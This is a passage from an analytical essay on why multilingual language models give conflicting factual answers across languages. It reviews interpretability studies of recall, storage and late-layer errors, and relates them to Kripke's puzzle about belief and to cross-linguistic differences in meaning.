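If a truth direction scored 119 as true in French and 75 as true in English, researchers would know that the model's verdicts conflict, but not why. Its weights might link Pollard to one figure for English questions and to another for French ones. They might store a single figure that the model fails to retrieve when asked in French, so it guesses. Or the model might retrieve 75 in the French run but lose it while wording the answer. Each explanation has some evidence behind it, and the explanations don't all lead to the same conclusion about belief.

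In 2023, Qi, Fernández and Bisazza published what appears to be the first systematic measurement of cross-lingual consistency. Wang and colleagues credit them with finding that models often give different answers to the same question in different languages, but note that they did not look for the cause. Wang and colleagues chose not to use the 2023 measure because it depends on the next token a model predicts. The Chinese words for South America and Antarctica begin with the same token, so a model that wrongly puts Vinson Massif, an Antarctic mountain, in South America would be marked correct if researchers checked only that token.

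Wang and colleagues compared whole answers instead and found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's correct answers overlapped by 87 percent between English and French, and by 62 percent between English and Chinese. A low overlap does not prove contradiction, since a model that gives the right answer in English may have no belief about the question in Chinese.

### How a model recalls a fact

Much of what researchers know about factual recall comes from models trained on English. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) summarises Geva and colleagues' 2023 account of the process. In this account, a model given the prompt "The capital of France is" first adds associated information, such as Paris and the French language, to the activation at "France". Information about what the prompt asks for then moves to the last word, "is", followed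 by information about the subject. Finally, attention steps extract the information that fits the question, and the model predicts "Paris".

Fierro and colleagues tested this account on three multilingual models with 3.7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts in up to 11 languages. They added noise to the subject of each prompt to disrupt the answer, then restored parts of the original computation to see which ones recovered it. In two of the models, restoring feed-forward layers at the subject's last token had a large effect, as it does in English models, but in the third, XGLM, it did not. In all three, restoring feed-forward layers near the output also helped recover the answer, whereas in the English model used for comparison, recovery at this late stage depended mostly on attention.

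They then used activation patching to find out where language comes in. In one test, they copied the activation at the last word of "France's capital is" into a run on *La capital de Alemania es* ("The capital of Germany is"). At certain layers, the model often answered "Berlin", in English. It hardly ever answered *París*. The copied activation therefore carried an instruction, to name the capital in English, but not yet an answer. The model applied this instruction to the Spanish word for Germany. Fierro and colleagues treat the activation as a function, which one can write as

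$$o = f_{r,L}(s),$$

where $s$ is the model's representation of the subject, $r$ is the relation asked about (here, being the capital), $L$ is the language of the answer and $o$ is the answer.

In XGLM and EuroLLM, information about the relation (here, "capital of") reaches the prompt's last word in earlier layers than information about the output language. Copying a middle-layer activation from "France's capital is" into a run on *El idioma oficial de Francia es* ("The official language of France is") often made the model answer *París*, in Spanish, because the activation specified a capital but not yet a language.

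A function formed in English that works on a Spanish subject is good evidence that the model represents Germany in much the same way in both languages. But $f$ depends on $L$ by the time the model extracts the answer, so a conflict could still arise there. The name "Kieron Pollard" is spelled the same in English and French, so $s$ may differ little between the two runs, yet the model could still have

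$$f_{\text{best score, en}}(\text{Pollard}) = 75, \qquad f_{\text{best score, fr}}(\text{Pollard}) = 119.$$

To test this, researchers could copy the English function into the French run before the answer has reached the last word. If the model then answered 75, its French representation of Pollard would be good enough to recover that figure, and the problem would lie in the French function. Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models recalled correctly, so we can't learn from their results whether this happens.

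### Separate copies of a fact

Researchers can test whether two languages rely on the same stored fact by changing the fact in one language and asking about it in the other. Knowledge editing alters some of a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently, for example by naming Rome as the capital of France. If the edit is made in English and the model also answers *Rome* in French, both languages probably use the changed weights. If it still answers *Paris* in French, it may have a separate copy of the fact for that language.

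*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024) uses editing methods in this way to measure how far languages share representations of facts. It finds that a model can answer consistently in two languages without a shared representation, particularly if the languages have different scripts. Script similarity was a dominant factor in how much representation the languages shared.

Two copies of the same fact count as one belief as long as they agree. But the finding weakens one argument for a single belief state, which is that storing each fact twice would waste capacity.

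The paper also estimates that accuracy in a model's best language could rise by up to 150 percent on average, for example from 20 to 50 percent, if its languages shared all their knowledge. This suggests that many facts are available to a model in a weaker language but not in its strongest one. We cannot tell from this estimate whether the model has a different answer in its strongest language or no answer.

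A failed transfer is also ambiguous. An edit made with an English prompt might change how the model processes that wording without altering the stored fact. The French answer would then stay the same even if both languages used that fact.

Other researchers have looked for stored facts in individual neurons. Some feed-forward neurons, called knowledge neurons, seem to help store particular facts, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that some of these are independent of language. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-7B answers two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Anna Faris?" (Faris is an American actress). The neurons important for answering overlapped substantially across languages. One group represents the United States in English, Chinese and Arabic. Switching off 50 of the important neurons brought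 accuracy close to zero, while switching off 50 random ones made almost no difference.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model stores its factual knowledge in shared neurons but fails to retrieve it in some languages. However, a neuron for the concept of the United States doesn't encode the fact that Faris is American, so a model could still link her to different countries in different languages.

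These studies give some evidence of both duplicate and shared storage. They give no direct evidence that a model stores conflicting facts for different languages, although training texts that contradict each other could well cause this.

### A fact the model does not reach

Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-3B to find out where recall fails. They asked it for 10 kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and musicians' instruments, in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. It answered 21.3 percent of the questions correctly. In 21.7 percent of the errors, the right answer appeared in English around layer 21, but the model failed to give it in the language of the question. In the other 78.3 percent of errors, the right answer never ranked first, even in English.

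By this count, most errors happen before the model has an answer to put into words. However, the researchers do not appear to have excluded facts that the model also gets wrong in English. Some of the 78.3 percent are probably facts that it doesn't know in any language, so they don't reflect a conflict between languages.

A comparison with English prompts gives better evidence of a retrieval problem. For a prompt about Thailand's official religion, the lens may show "religion" at the last position some layers before "Buddhism", a sign that the model has identified the requested attribute. At layer 16, this happened for 43.3 percent of English prompts but only 32.7 percent of non-English prompts.

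Lu and colleagues then tried to strengthen this step. They took prompts that began with five solved examples, averaged the activations at the last position over all languages and kinds of fact, and added the resulting vector at layer 3 in new runs. The right English answer appeared more often in the middle layers. Together, this vector and a second one that helps the model express the answer raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points across the five languages.

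An average over hundreds of prompts contains almost nothing about Thailand. If adding that average vector leads the model to the right religion, the fact was already in the weights, and the model could use it in Japanese or Korean with some help. The method also worked on kinds of fact that the researchers had left out of the average, which suggests that the vector doesn't just favour common answers to the kinds of question it came from. On those facts, it did better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back.

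Sun and colleagues trace the failure to attention heads that collect the wrong information. When they asked about Faris in English, one of these heads attended to information about America, and the model answered "Washington". When they asked in Italian, the same head attended to information about Canada, and the model answered "Toronto". When the researchers made the "America" neurons ten times stronger in the Italian run and suppressed the "Canada" neurons by the same factor, the model answered "Washington".

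The researchers supplied the answer to the first step, Faris's nationality, when they strengthened the "America" neurons. The result therefore shows only that the model can get from America to Washington in Italian. The model may still be unable to recall the nationality in Italian.

Retraining 40 important attention heads on Japanese questions doubled accuracy in Japanese, from 10 to 20 percent, and raised it in the other languages too, which suggests that the heads serve the same function across languages. But before retraining, the model answered only 23 percent of the questions correctly in English and 20 percent in Italian, and retraining raised its English score by over 4 points. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better two-step reasoning in general, rather than better access to facts in languages other than English.

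Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, corrected errors by patching in activations from English. In their main example, Llama 3.1 8B read a short passage and chose one of four answers to a question about it. They took 148 questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied the English activation at the next-to-last position into the Italian run. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9 percent of the errors.

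Some of these corrections did not depend on the content of the passage. If the right answer was B, the English activation might have just pushed the model towards the letter B. To test this, the researchers copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter, which fixed about 28 percent of the errors. The remaining 41 percentage points depended on the English text having the same meaning as the Italian text.

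This is fairly good evidence that the problem arose before the later layers. If late, Italian-specific components had been supplying the wrong answers, patching in an English activation at layer 14 should not have helped so often, because those components would still have acted after it. The later layers could evidently use the right content once they had it. But the patch brought in the result of reading the English passage, so it doesn't show that the Italian run contained the right answer in any form. The task also tested comprehension, with the answer in the text, so the results may not carry over to facts that a model has to recall from its weights, such as Pollard's score.

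### A fact lost on the way to words

Wang and colleagues looked at errors closer to the output. They took a set of 2,619 facts in 17 languages and selected the questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in another language. They then used the logit lens to track the ranks of the right and wrong answers across layers.

When Llama 2 answered wrongly, the right answer still grew stronger through the middle layers, much as it did when the model answered correctly. From about layer 28 of 32, the model shifted to the language of the question, and the wrong answer overtook the right one. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model had "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers but answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". Asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, it switched from "Amsterdam" to "The Hague".

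The curves show the wrong answer only in the language of the question, so they would not reveal an English "Toronto" that was already close behind "Ottawa" in the middle layers. In many of the individual cases the researchers examined, the right English answer ranked first, but a wrong one may still have been close behind.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues skipped the last part of the computation. Using examples that the model had answered correctly, they fitted a linear map from a late layer $n$ to the final layer $N$:

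$$h^{(N)} \approx W h^{(n)} + b.$$

Replacing the final computations with the map raised average accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1 percent in Llama 2 and from 43.2 to 51.7 percent in the small BLOOM model. The net number of errors fell by about 15 percent in both models. The last layers evidently cause some errors, but many have another cause or arise before the map takes over (at layer 30 in Llama 2).

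Lu and colleagues' second vector provides better evidence that a model can retrieve a fact and still answer wrongly. Their model used partly different neurons to translate a word on request than to express a recalled answer in another language, so they added a vector at layer 21 that pushes it towards translation. In cases where the right English answer had appeared, this raised the share of correct final answers from 39.6 to 67.7 percent. Because the same vector was used for every language and kind of fact, it could not have supplied the missing answers, which must already have been present in the runs.

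Lu and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of errors to this stage, whereas Wang and colleagues consider it the main cause of inconsistency. The difference may come largely from the choice of questions. Wang and colleagues kept only those the model answered correctly in English, which excludes facts the model hadn't stored at all.

Calling these failures errors of wording may also be too generous to the one-state position. A model that merely failed to translate "Ottawa" into Chinese might misspell it or leave it in English, but "Toronto" is a different city. Something in the last layers made "Toronto" more probable, perhaps a Chinese-specific association between Canada and its largest city. If the model also said in Chinese that the Canadian parliament meets in Toronto, this association would look more like part of a separate belief than a slip. Lu and colleagues' vector corrects many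 such errors, which suggests that most of them do not reflect a separate belief.

### Answers that vary more in one language

These studies mostly rely on a model's most probable answer, so they can't easily distinguish a strongly favored wrong answer from a near tie. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, sampled repeatedly and concluded that a model's answers in another language are usually just more spread out, rather than concentrated on a different answer.

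One test question asks when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from a Wikipedia page that exists only in Hindi. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year when asked in Hindi but often a wrong one in Hebrew. Its answers in other languages scatter around 1992, though they should have little to do with that year if the model could not reach the fact in those languages at all.

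Piratla and colleagues call an error biased if the most probable answer differs between the two languages, and unbiased if the most probable answer is the same but the model is less sure of it. In their model of unbiased error, the second language has a flatter version of the same probabilities. If only two answers are possible, and the right one has probability $p$ in English and $q$ in French, then

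$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose that 75 and 119 are the only possible answers, and that 75 is right. The model gives 75 with probability 0.9 in English and 0.55 in French, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.09. A single English answer and a single French one then disagree with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.46.$$

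The model contradicts itself almost half the time, although 75 is its most probable answer in both languages. Now suppose that the probability of 75 in French is 0.1. No positive $\gamma$ can produce this, because flattening can bring the probability down towards 0.5 but never below it. The two answers disagree with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Majority voting distinguishes the two cases. Researchers ask many times in each language and compare the most frequent answers.

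| Probability of 75 (English, French) | One answer each | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 55% | 46% disagree | 37% | 16% |
| 90%, 10% | 82% disagree | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Voting gradually removes the disagreement in the first case but increases it in the second, because it removes the few instances where the languages agreed by chance.

Piratla and colleagues ran this kind of test on five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They collected ten answers to each question. One set of questions came from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and they compared answers in that language with answers in 11 others. The other set contained multiple-choice questions that each mixed languages. The answers in both sets became more alike as the researchers combined more of them. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90 percent of questions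 in the first set and 95 percent in the second.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they include questions on which the languages never disagreed. If a model's answers agreed from the start on 80 of 100 questions and voting left a mismatch on 5, the error would count as unbiased for 95 percent of questions, yet a quarter of the original disagreements would remain. For the Wikipedia questions, the researchers also averaged the answers from all 11 other languages before comparing them with the original, so a bias towards too early a year in French and too late a year in Hebrew could cancel out.

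A fact with a Wikipedia page in only one language is less likely to have rival versions in other languages, so the test provides little evidence about disputed questions such as who invented the radio. French and Russian texts may credit different people, and a model could learn both claims. Noise may explain most disagreements about obscure facts but few of those about disputed ones.

The study does give a reason for caution about single answers at temperature zero, like those that Arora and colleagues collected from Claude v2. In one test, Gemini's answers about Kreeda Bharti averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature but were always 1986 at temperature zero. This can happen because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives 75 a probability of 40 percent, 119 a probability of 25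 percent, and 104 and 101 a probability of 10 percent each. The most probable first digit is 1, at 45 percent, and choosing the most probable digit at each later step produces 119. Claude v2's French answer could have been 119 even if 75 was the most probable figure overall.

### What each explanation implies for belief

If a model stores 75 as the answer for English and 119 for French, and its related answers are divided the same way, it is reasonable to say that it has several belief states. This would be the strongest evidence for that view that research on storage could provide, but so far researchers have found only duplicate copies of the same answer.

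If the French answer goes wrong only in the wording, that favours a single belief state, because the model has already reached 75 before the error. Sampling noise also favours a single belief state, because the model leans towards the same answer in both languages. A model that says 75 only 55 percent of the time in French has hardly any opinion in that language, but it does not have a contrary one. The model could also be described as two fragments with different degrees of confidence, but the answers can be explained without that description.

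If a fact is stored in the weights but isn't retrieved by questions in French, that mechanism alone won't settle whether the model has one belief state or several. A defender of one belief state can say that the model has a figure for Pollard and fails to retrieve it in French, just as a person may know a colleague's name and fail to recall it under pressure. A fragmentationist can count the same failure as fragmentation, since philosophers such as Elga and Rayo describe fragmented believers by what information is available to them under which conditions.

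### Telling an error of access from a fragment

The two descriptions predict different behavior when a French question fails to bring up 75. If the error is one of access, the model fills the gap with whatever seems plausible. If the model instead has a French fragment that contains 119, that answer should be stable and hard to change.

| Test | Error of access | French fragment containing 119 |
|---|---|---|
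| Ask many times in French, with varied wording | Several different figures | Mostly 119 |
| Strengthen recall in the French run with a general vector | 75 becomes more common | 119 remains as common or becomes more so |
| Edit the English figure from 75 to 88 | French answers that were 75 become 88 | French answers remain 119 |

The test with a recall vector may be the most informative, since Lu and colleagues' vector helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Better recall should make the model more confident in 119 if it has a separate record of that number for French, and should change the French answer to 75 if 119 was a guess. The vector must be derived from prompts in many languages, as theirs was, because one derived only from English prompts might simply switch the model to an English fragment.

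The editing test works only if the model sometimes answers 75 in French before the edit. If it never does, an unchanged French answer could mean either that the model stores a separate record for French or that it still can't retrieve the shared one. Researchers would do better to choose facts that the model recalls in French perhaps half the time.

A model that misidentified Pollard as another batsman when prompted in French would look fragmented in the first test. To check for this, researchers could copy the English activation at Pollard's name into the French run, at a layer where the model has identified the player but not yet retrieved his score. If the answer changed to 75, the model had probably misidentified the player in French rather than stored a separate belief about his score.

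Piratla and colleagues asked questions in one language but wrote the names in the original language of the fact, so that a Hebrew question might contain a name in Hindi script. This recovered 60 to 70 percent of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost when the questions were translated. If the models had a separate belief state for Hebrew, it should have guided their answers to these questions too, since everything but the name was in Hebrew. A fragmentationist could reply that the script of the name determines which fragment is active, but then the fragments would no longer correspond to languages.

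The content of a wrong answer can also be a clue. Sun and colleagues' model answered "Toronto" when asked in Italian for the capital of Anna Faris's country. If the model had an Italian fragment whose only error was that Faris is Canadian, it should have answered "Ottawa". To answer "Toronto", it would also need a false belief about Canada's capital. A loose association with Canada is a simpler explanation, and researchers could check it by asking the model in Italian for Faris's nationality and for the capital of Canada separately.

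Sometimes a model gives an answer in only one language. It may answer 75 every time it is asked in English for Pollard's best score, but reply in French that it doesn't know, however researchers phrase the question. If a general vector or a few solved examples bring out 75 in French, the failure is shallow, and "error of access" is the natural description. If only English activations bring it out, the information is available only in English. A fragmentationist would call that a division in the model's beliefs, and a defender of one belief state would call it a permanent failure of recall, but both would expect the same answers from the model.

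## Whether the two questions mean the same

Two answers conflict only if the questions mean the same thing. That is a fairly safe assumption for a question about Pollard's highest score, since a number of runs is the same in English and French. It is less safe for questions about beauty, knowledge or danger. Even when the translation is perfect, someone can accept a sentence and deny its translation without seeming to make a mistake in reasoning.

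### Pierre and the two names of London

In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) describes Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. From what he hears about London, he concludes that it is pretty and says *Londres est jolie*. Later he moves to an ugly part of London where nobody speaks French, and he learns English from his neighbours without translating. He learns to call the city "London", rarely leaves his district, and says "London is not pretty". He still says *Londres est jolie*, because he thinks Londres is a different city.

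Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke states two principles that people rely on when they report what others believe. The disquotational principle holds that if a normal speaker of a language sincerely assents to a sentence after reflection, the speaker believes what the sentence says. "Sincerely" rules out lying and irony, and "after reflection" rules out slips. The principle of translation holds that if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, any translation of it expresses a truth in the other language. Together they give this result:

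1. Pierre sincerely assents to *Londres est jolie*. By disquotation in French, *Pierre croit que Londres est jolie*.
2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre sincerely assents to "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

So Pierre believes a claim and its negation. Kripke finds this hard to accept, because Pierre may be a leading logician who would never let a contradiction pass, and what he lacks is information rather than logical skill. Suppose that all he had said in French was that if New York is pretty, London is too. This and his English belief that London is not pretty together imply that New York is not pretty. Pierre cannot draw that conclusion, and would be reasoning badly if he did, since for all he knows the two premises are about different cities.

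A stronger form of the disquotational principle adds that a speaker who is not reticent and does not assent to a sentence lacks the belief it expresses. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty, but we concluded in step 2 that he does. The stronger principle therefore makes our own description of Pierre contradictory.

It doesn't help to deny him one of the beliefs. He hasn't changed his mind about anything he believed in French, and he talks about Londres just as his compatriots do. As for the English belief, if an electric shock wiped out all his French, he would be exactly like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. It would be odd if he had gained that belief by losing memories.

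The same two principles imply that Claude v2 believed Pollard's highest score was 75 and also believed it was 119, but a model meets their conditions less easily than Pierre does. A single answer at temperature zero is hardly assent after reflection, though a model that works through the question and checks its figure before answering comes closer. The condition about reticence also matters, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to rate topics in Hindi, it may have had the same opinions as in English and declined to give them.

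### Replies to the puzzle

Kripke says he has no firm view about the solution. One reply, in the tradition of Frege, is that Pierre thinks of the city in two ways, as the enchanting capital he once heard about and as the dismal place where he lives, so the two names differ in meaning for him and he has not contradicted himself. Kripke answers that the descriptions need not differ. Pierre could learn in each language that the city is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace. If he also takes *Angleterre* and "England" for two countries, and the two pronunciations of "Buckingham" for names of two palaces, he can still believe that there are two cities.

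Other philosophers accept that Pierre has contradictory beliefs but deny that this makes him irrational. They use John Perry's distinction between what a person believes and how the person believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* illustrates the distinction with Lois Lane, who thinks that Superman is strong and that Clark Kent is not. On this view, someone is irrational only if they believe a claim and its negation in the same way. Refusing to assent to a sentence shows only that the person does not accept the claim when thinking of it in one particular way. So Pierre is not being illogical, and we do not contradict ourselves when we describe his beliefs. In *Illogical Belief* (1989), Nathan Salmon argues that Kripke's objection to such a view tacitly assumes principles about belief and deductive reasoning.

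One could also reject one of Kripke's principles. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief to Pierre, and some reason to think that he has neither. Someone could instead deny that "London" translates *Londres*. Kripke calls this desperate, because students learn this as the standard translation, and without it nobody could report in English what the French believe about London. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* more mildly suggests that a faithful belief report sometimes has to be long-winded and mention "the place called 'Londres' in French".

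Stricter rules for translation would not be enough, because Kripke's other example involves no translation, as Nagasawa (2008) points out in *A Solution to Kripke's Puzzle*. As Foster (2005) retells it in *A Puzzle about Kripke's Puzzle*, Peter hears of a pianist called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had musical talent. Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski and agrees that Paderewski had no musical talent. The pianist and the prime minister are the same man, and Peter has used one name in one language throughout.

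An access table of the kind Elga and Rayo propose, or a list of Pierre's dispositions, could fully describe what he will say in each language. Kripke grants that such complete descriptions exist, but warns that they don't answer whether Pierre believes that London is pretty. This need not trouble Schwitzgebel, who thinks that in some cases there is no further fact. The objection is stronger against defenders of one belief state or of several, because both claim that there is an answer.

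Perry's distinction is the most useful of these replies for multilingual models. It allows one believer to hold conflicting beliefs without a failure of logic, so long as the believer holds them in different ways. Pierre holds his beliefs in different ways because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city. A model may already link both names to the same city, in which case this explanation would not apply to it.

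### Whether a shared feature removes the excuse

Suppose that "London" and *Londres* activate the same feature in a model. The model then seems to connect the two names, which Pierre failed to do. If it calls London pretty in French but denies this in English, it contradicts itself about what it represents as one city.

This argument requires a feature that stands for London in particular. A feature that is active for both names might stand only for large European capitals, which researchers could check by testing whether it is also active for "Paris". Sharing a general feature like that is not evidence that the model treats two names as names of one thing. As Kripke notes, many people know Feynman and Gell-Mann only as leading physicists, and they can still sensibly ask whether these are two people or one.

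Sharing a longer list of properties would not settle the matter either, since Pierre can attach the same list to both names and still believe they name two cities. However, he can do this only if he has also failed to connect some other pair of names, such as "England" and *Angleterre*. A model that used the same features in both languages for England, the palace and everything else it associates with the city could not be confused in this way. The evidence for shared features falls well short of that. Languages share only some of a model's features, and even the shared ones are not always interchangeable, so a model with a partly shared representation of London would still be partly in Pierre's position.

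The feature for London may also be active in both languages without affecting the French answer. French travel writing might link the word *Londres* to *jolie* so strongly that the answer does not depend on the feature. Researchers could test this by replacing the feature with the one for a plainer city, such as Birmingham, in both the English and French runs. If only the English verdict changed, the French verdict would not depend on the shared feature, and the feature's activity in French would not be evidence that the model contradicts itself.

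If the feature passes both tests, the model has the information that Pierre lacks, and it will presumably answer, if asked, that *Londres* is French for "London". But Pierre can call both his opinions to mind at once, whereas a model answering in French has no access to its answer in a separate English run. Its position resembles that of Lewis, who had no trouble with the names in Princeton but hadn't put his beliefs about the street and the railway together. The shared feature therefore means that contradictory answers can't be excused by ignorance that the two names refer to one city. They can still be excused by the model's not having put them together, but only until both appear in the same conversation. Shown both, Pierre would keep them because he thinks they are about two cities, but a model with the information that there is one city should recognize that something is wrong.

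Researchers could also deliberately put a model in Pierre's position. They would train it on French texts that praise an invented town under one name and English texts that disparage it under another, with nothing to connect the names. If its answers about the town conflicted, the explanation could be the same as for Pierre, that it had not learned that both names refer to one town. The researchers would then train it further on texts that say they do, until it could state this in both languages, and ask about the town again. If its answers still conflicted, not knowing that the names refer to the same town could not be the cause.

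The Pollard case is closer to Peter's than to Pierre's, because "Kieron Pollard" is spelled the same in both languages. Claude v2 may have taken the name in a French sentence to refer to a different player. If so, its two figures would be no more contradictory than Peter's two opinions of Paderewski. The remedy would then be the experiment that copies the English activation at Pollard's name into the French run.

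Foster's simpler solution for cities is that they have pretty parts and ugly parts, so both of Pierre's sentences may be true. That seems right for many questions people ask chatbots, but it doesn't work for a highest score, which is a single number.

### Translations with different meanings

In Kripke's example, the translation is correct and Pierre is missing a fact about the world. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that some everyday words differ in meaning from their translations, so speakers of two languages can correctly give opposite answers to what looks like one question, even when no one is missing a fact.

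Their example is knowing how to do something. In an earlier study, Mizumoto gave English and Japanese speakers, roughly 100 per language for each case, short descriptions of a person. In the Ski Case, someone who has never skied learns about it from textbooks and videos. Of the Japanese speakers, 68 percent said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 19 percent of the English speakers. In the Karaoke Case, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training. Of the English speakers, 79 percent said that this person knows how to sing well, compared with 17 percent of the Japanese speakers.

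The reversal makes the example persuasive. If Japanese speakers were just more willing to ascribe knowledge, they should have said yes more often in both cases. Mizumoto and colleagues think a difference in meaning is more plausible than a cultural explanation, which would need two large effects in opposite directions. They cite a linguistic analysis in which the Japanese construction concerns how one ought to do something, while the English one concerns what a person is able to do. On this analysis, a reader of ski manuals knows how one ought to ski but isn't able to do it.

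The translation appears to be correct. Mizumoto and colleagues had ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL translate such sentences in both directions, and apart from small deviations, both systems translated each construction as the other. The researchers conclude that a correct translation can turn a true sentence into a false one. This conflicts with Kripke's principle of translation, which holds that a translation must at least keep a sentence's truth value to preserve its meaning. So either the Japanese construction does not strictly translate "knows how", and no better translation can be found in a dictionary, or the principle fails for some ordinary words. In both cases, answering "yes" in Japanese and "no" in English is not a contradiction.

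In the Ski Case, developers then have to choose between a model that gives the same answer in every language and one that uses each language as its speakers do. Between June and September 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues put the stories to four chatbots, five times each, with five more attempts if the answers varied. The table shows the share of speakers who answered yes and the number of yes answers from the chatbots.

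| | Ski, English | Ski, Japanese | Karaoke, English | Karaoke, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speakers | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

ChatGPT and Claude gave the same answers in both languages, so they disagreed with Japanese speakers in the Ski Case and English speakers in the Karaoke Case. Microsoft's Copilot agreed with the speakers of each language. In the Karaoke Case, Gemini gave the opposite answer to the speakers of each language. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4o, and Mizumoto and colleagues suggest that they differed because of how Microsoft and OpenAI trained their products, though they acknowledge that neither company may have intended the difference. Hidden instructions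 to the chatbot could explain it just as well.

The trials were few and the systems are old, and the chatbots' comments do not suggest a considered policy. When the researchers pointed out that Copilot had answered differently in the two languages, it treated this as a mistake and corrected itself, but not always in the same direction. Gemini defended having different answers three times, always in Japanese.

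Still, the example shows that comparing a model's answers across languages isn't enough to tell whether it has one belief state or several. Copilot's answers differ, but it could have a single belief state, in which the reader of manuals understands the technique and can't do it, that English and Japanese speakers describe differently. ChatGPT gives the same answer in both languages, which is a misuse of Japanese if the speakers are right. To find out what a model believes about the skier, researchers could ask questions that mean the same in both languages, such as whether this person has ever stood on skis, could describe how to turn, or would get down a gentle slope without falling. If those answers match, the disagreement over "knows how" is about words.

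This also affects how to read the internal evidence. Mizumoto and colleagues hold that a model's middle-layer representations need not predict its answers, and that a model with one common concept could still answer differently in each language because it follows that language's norms. Suppose the logit lens showed "no" in the middle layers of a Japanese run about the skier, and *hai* ("yes") overtaking it near the end. The curves would look like those Wang and colleagues found when "Toronto" overtook "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada. But unlike "Toronto", which is wrong in every language, *hai* may be the right answer in Japanese. A late change in one language is an error only if the question has the same correct answer in both languages.

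It is unclear how many questions have this problem. Mizumoto and colleagues expect similar differences for words such as "intention" and "truth", and assume that most languages fall somewhere between English and Japanese. The problem probably affects surveys of models' values more than questions about scores and capitals, because the surveys depend on words like "duty".

### What a second language does to English concepts

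The other languages a model has learned might also change what it associates with a word. In *Double Trouble* (August 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents concepts in English, using 40 small models with 310 million parameters each. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian. The models had the same design, tokenizer and training recipe.

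Two separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so the researchers first had to bring them into line. They found the rotation that best matched the two models on 3,000 common English words. Then they took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each one fell along 50 contrasts, such as the one from white to red. A model that had learned Chinese might place "wedding dress" nearer to red than an English-only model does. For contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

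$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w \in C}\left|\,x^a_w \cdot u^a_i - x^b_w \cdot u^b_i\,\right|,$$

where $C$ is the set of concepts, $x_w$ is the activation for concept $w$, and $u_i$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. From this the researchers subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point.

A positive difference remained in all 32 comparisons. It was tiny in the first representation of the words and on average largest in the middle layers. It also remained when the two models were trained on the same amount of English, and when they were trained on different English documents.

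But the effect is small. When the amount of English was equal, the median excess was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with a disagreement of about 2.3 between English-only models. When the total amount of training was equal, it was 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 3.2, but in that case the English-only model had been trained on twice as much English. Chance in training therefore shifts English concepts much more than a second language does. The effect is also not especially cultural, because common physical terms, such as words for body parts, shifted at least as much as words for customs and values. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition and did not measure the text the models produce.

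The comparison is between the English of two models, so it can't show that a single model has separate English and Chinese concepts of a wedding dress. If anything, it suggests that the languages share a concept, because the bilingual model's English would be less likely to shift if its Chinese were entirely separate. This is only weak evidence, since the shift could also come from the two languages competing for the same limited set of parameters, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge. If the languages do share a concept, it may be a compromise that matches neither an English-only model's concept nor a Chinese-only model's.

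To learn about one model, researchers would have to compare "wedding dress" and its Chinese translation within that model, using the same direction to represent the contrast for both. A large gap would show that the model associates the two expressions with different things, but not that they differ in meaning. Someone who thinks of London as foggy and someone who thinks of it as expensive are thinking of the same city. Similarly, if a model places a wedding dress nearer to red, that position does not amount to a claim that wedding dresses are red.

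### Language as a cue to the audience

Even if every word matches, a model can infer something about the person asking from the language of the question. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a set of 15 questions based on a large international survey of values. She used English and five other languages, with human translations, and asked each question three times.

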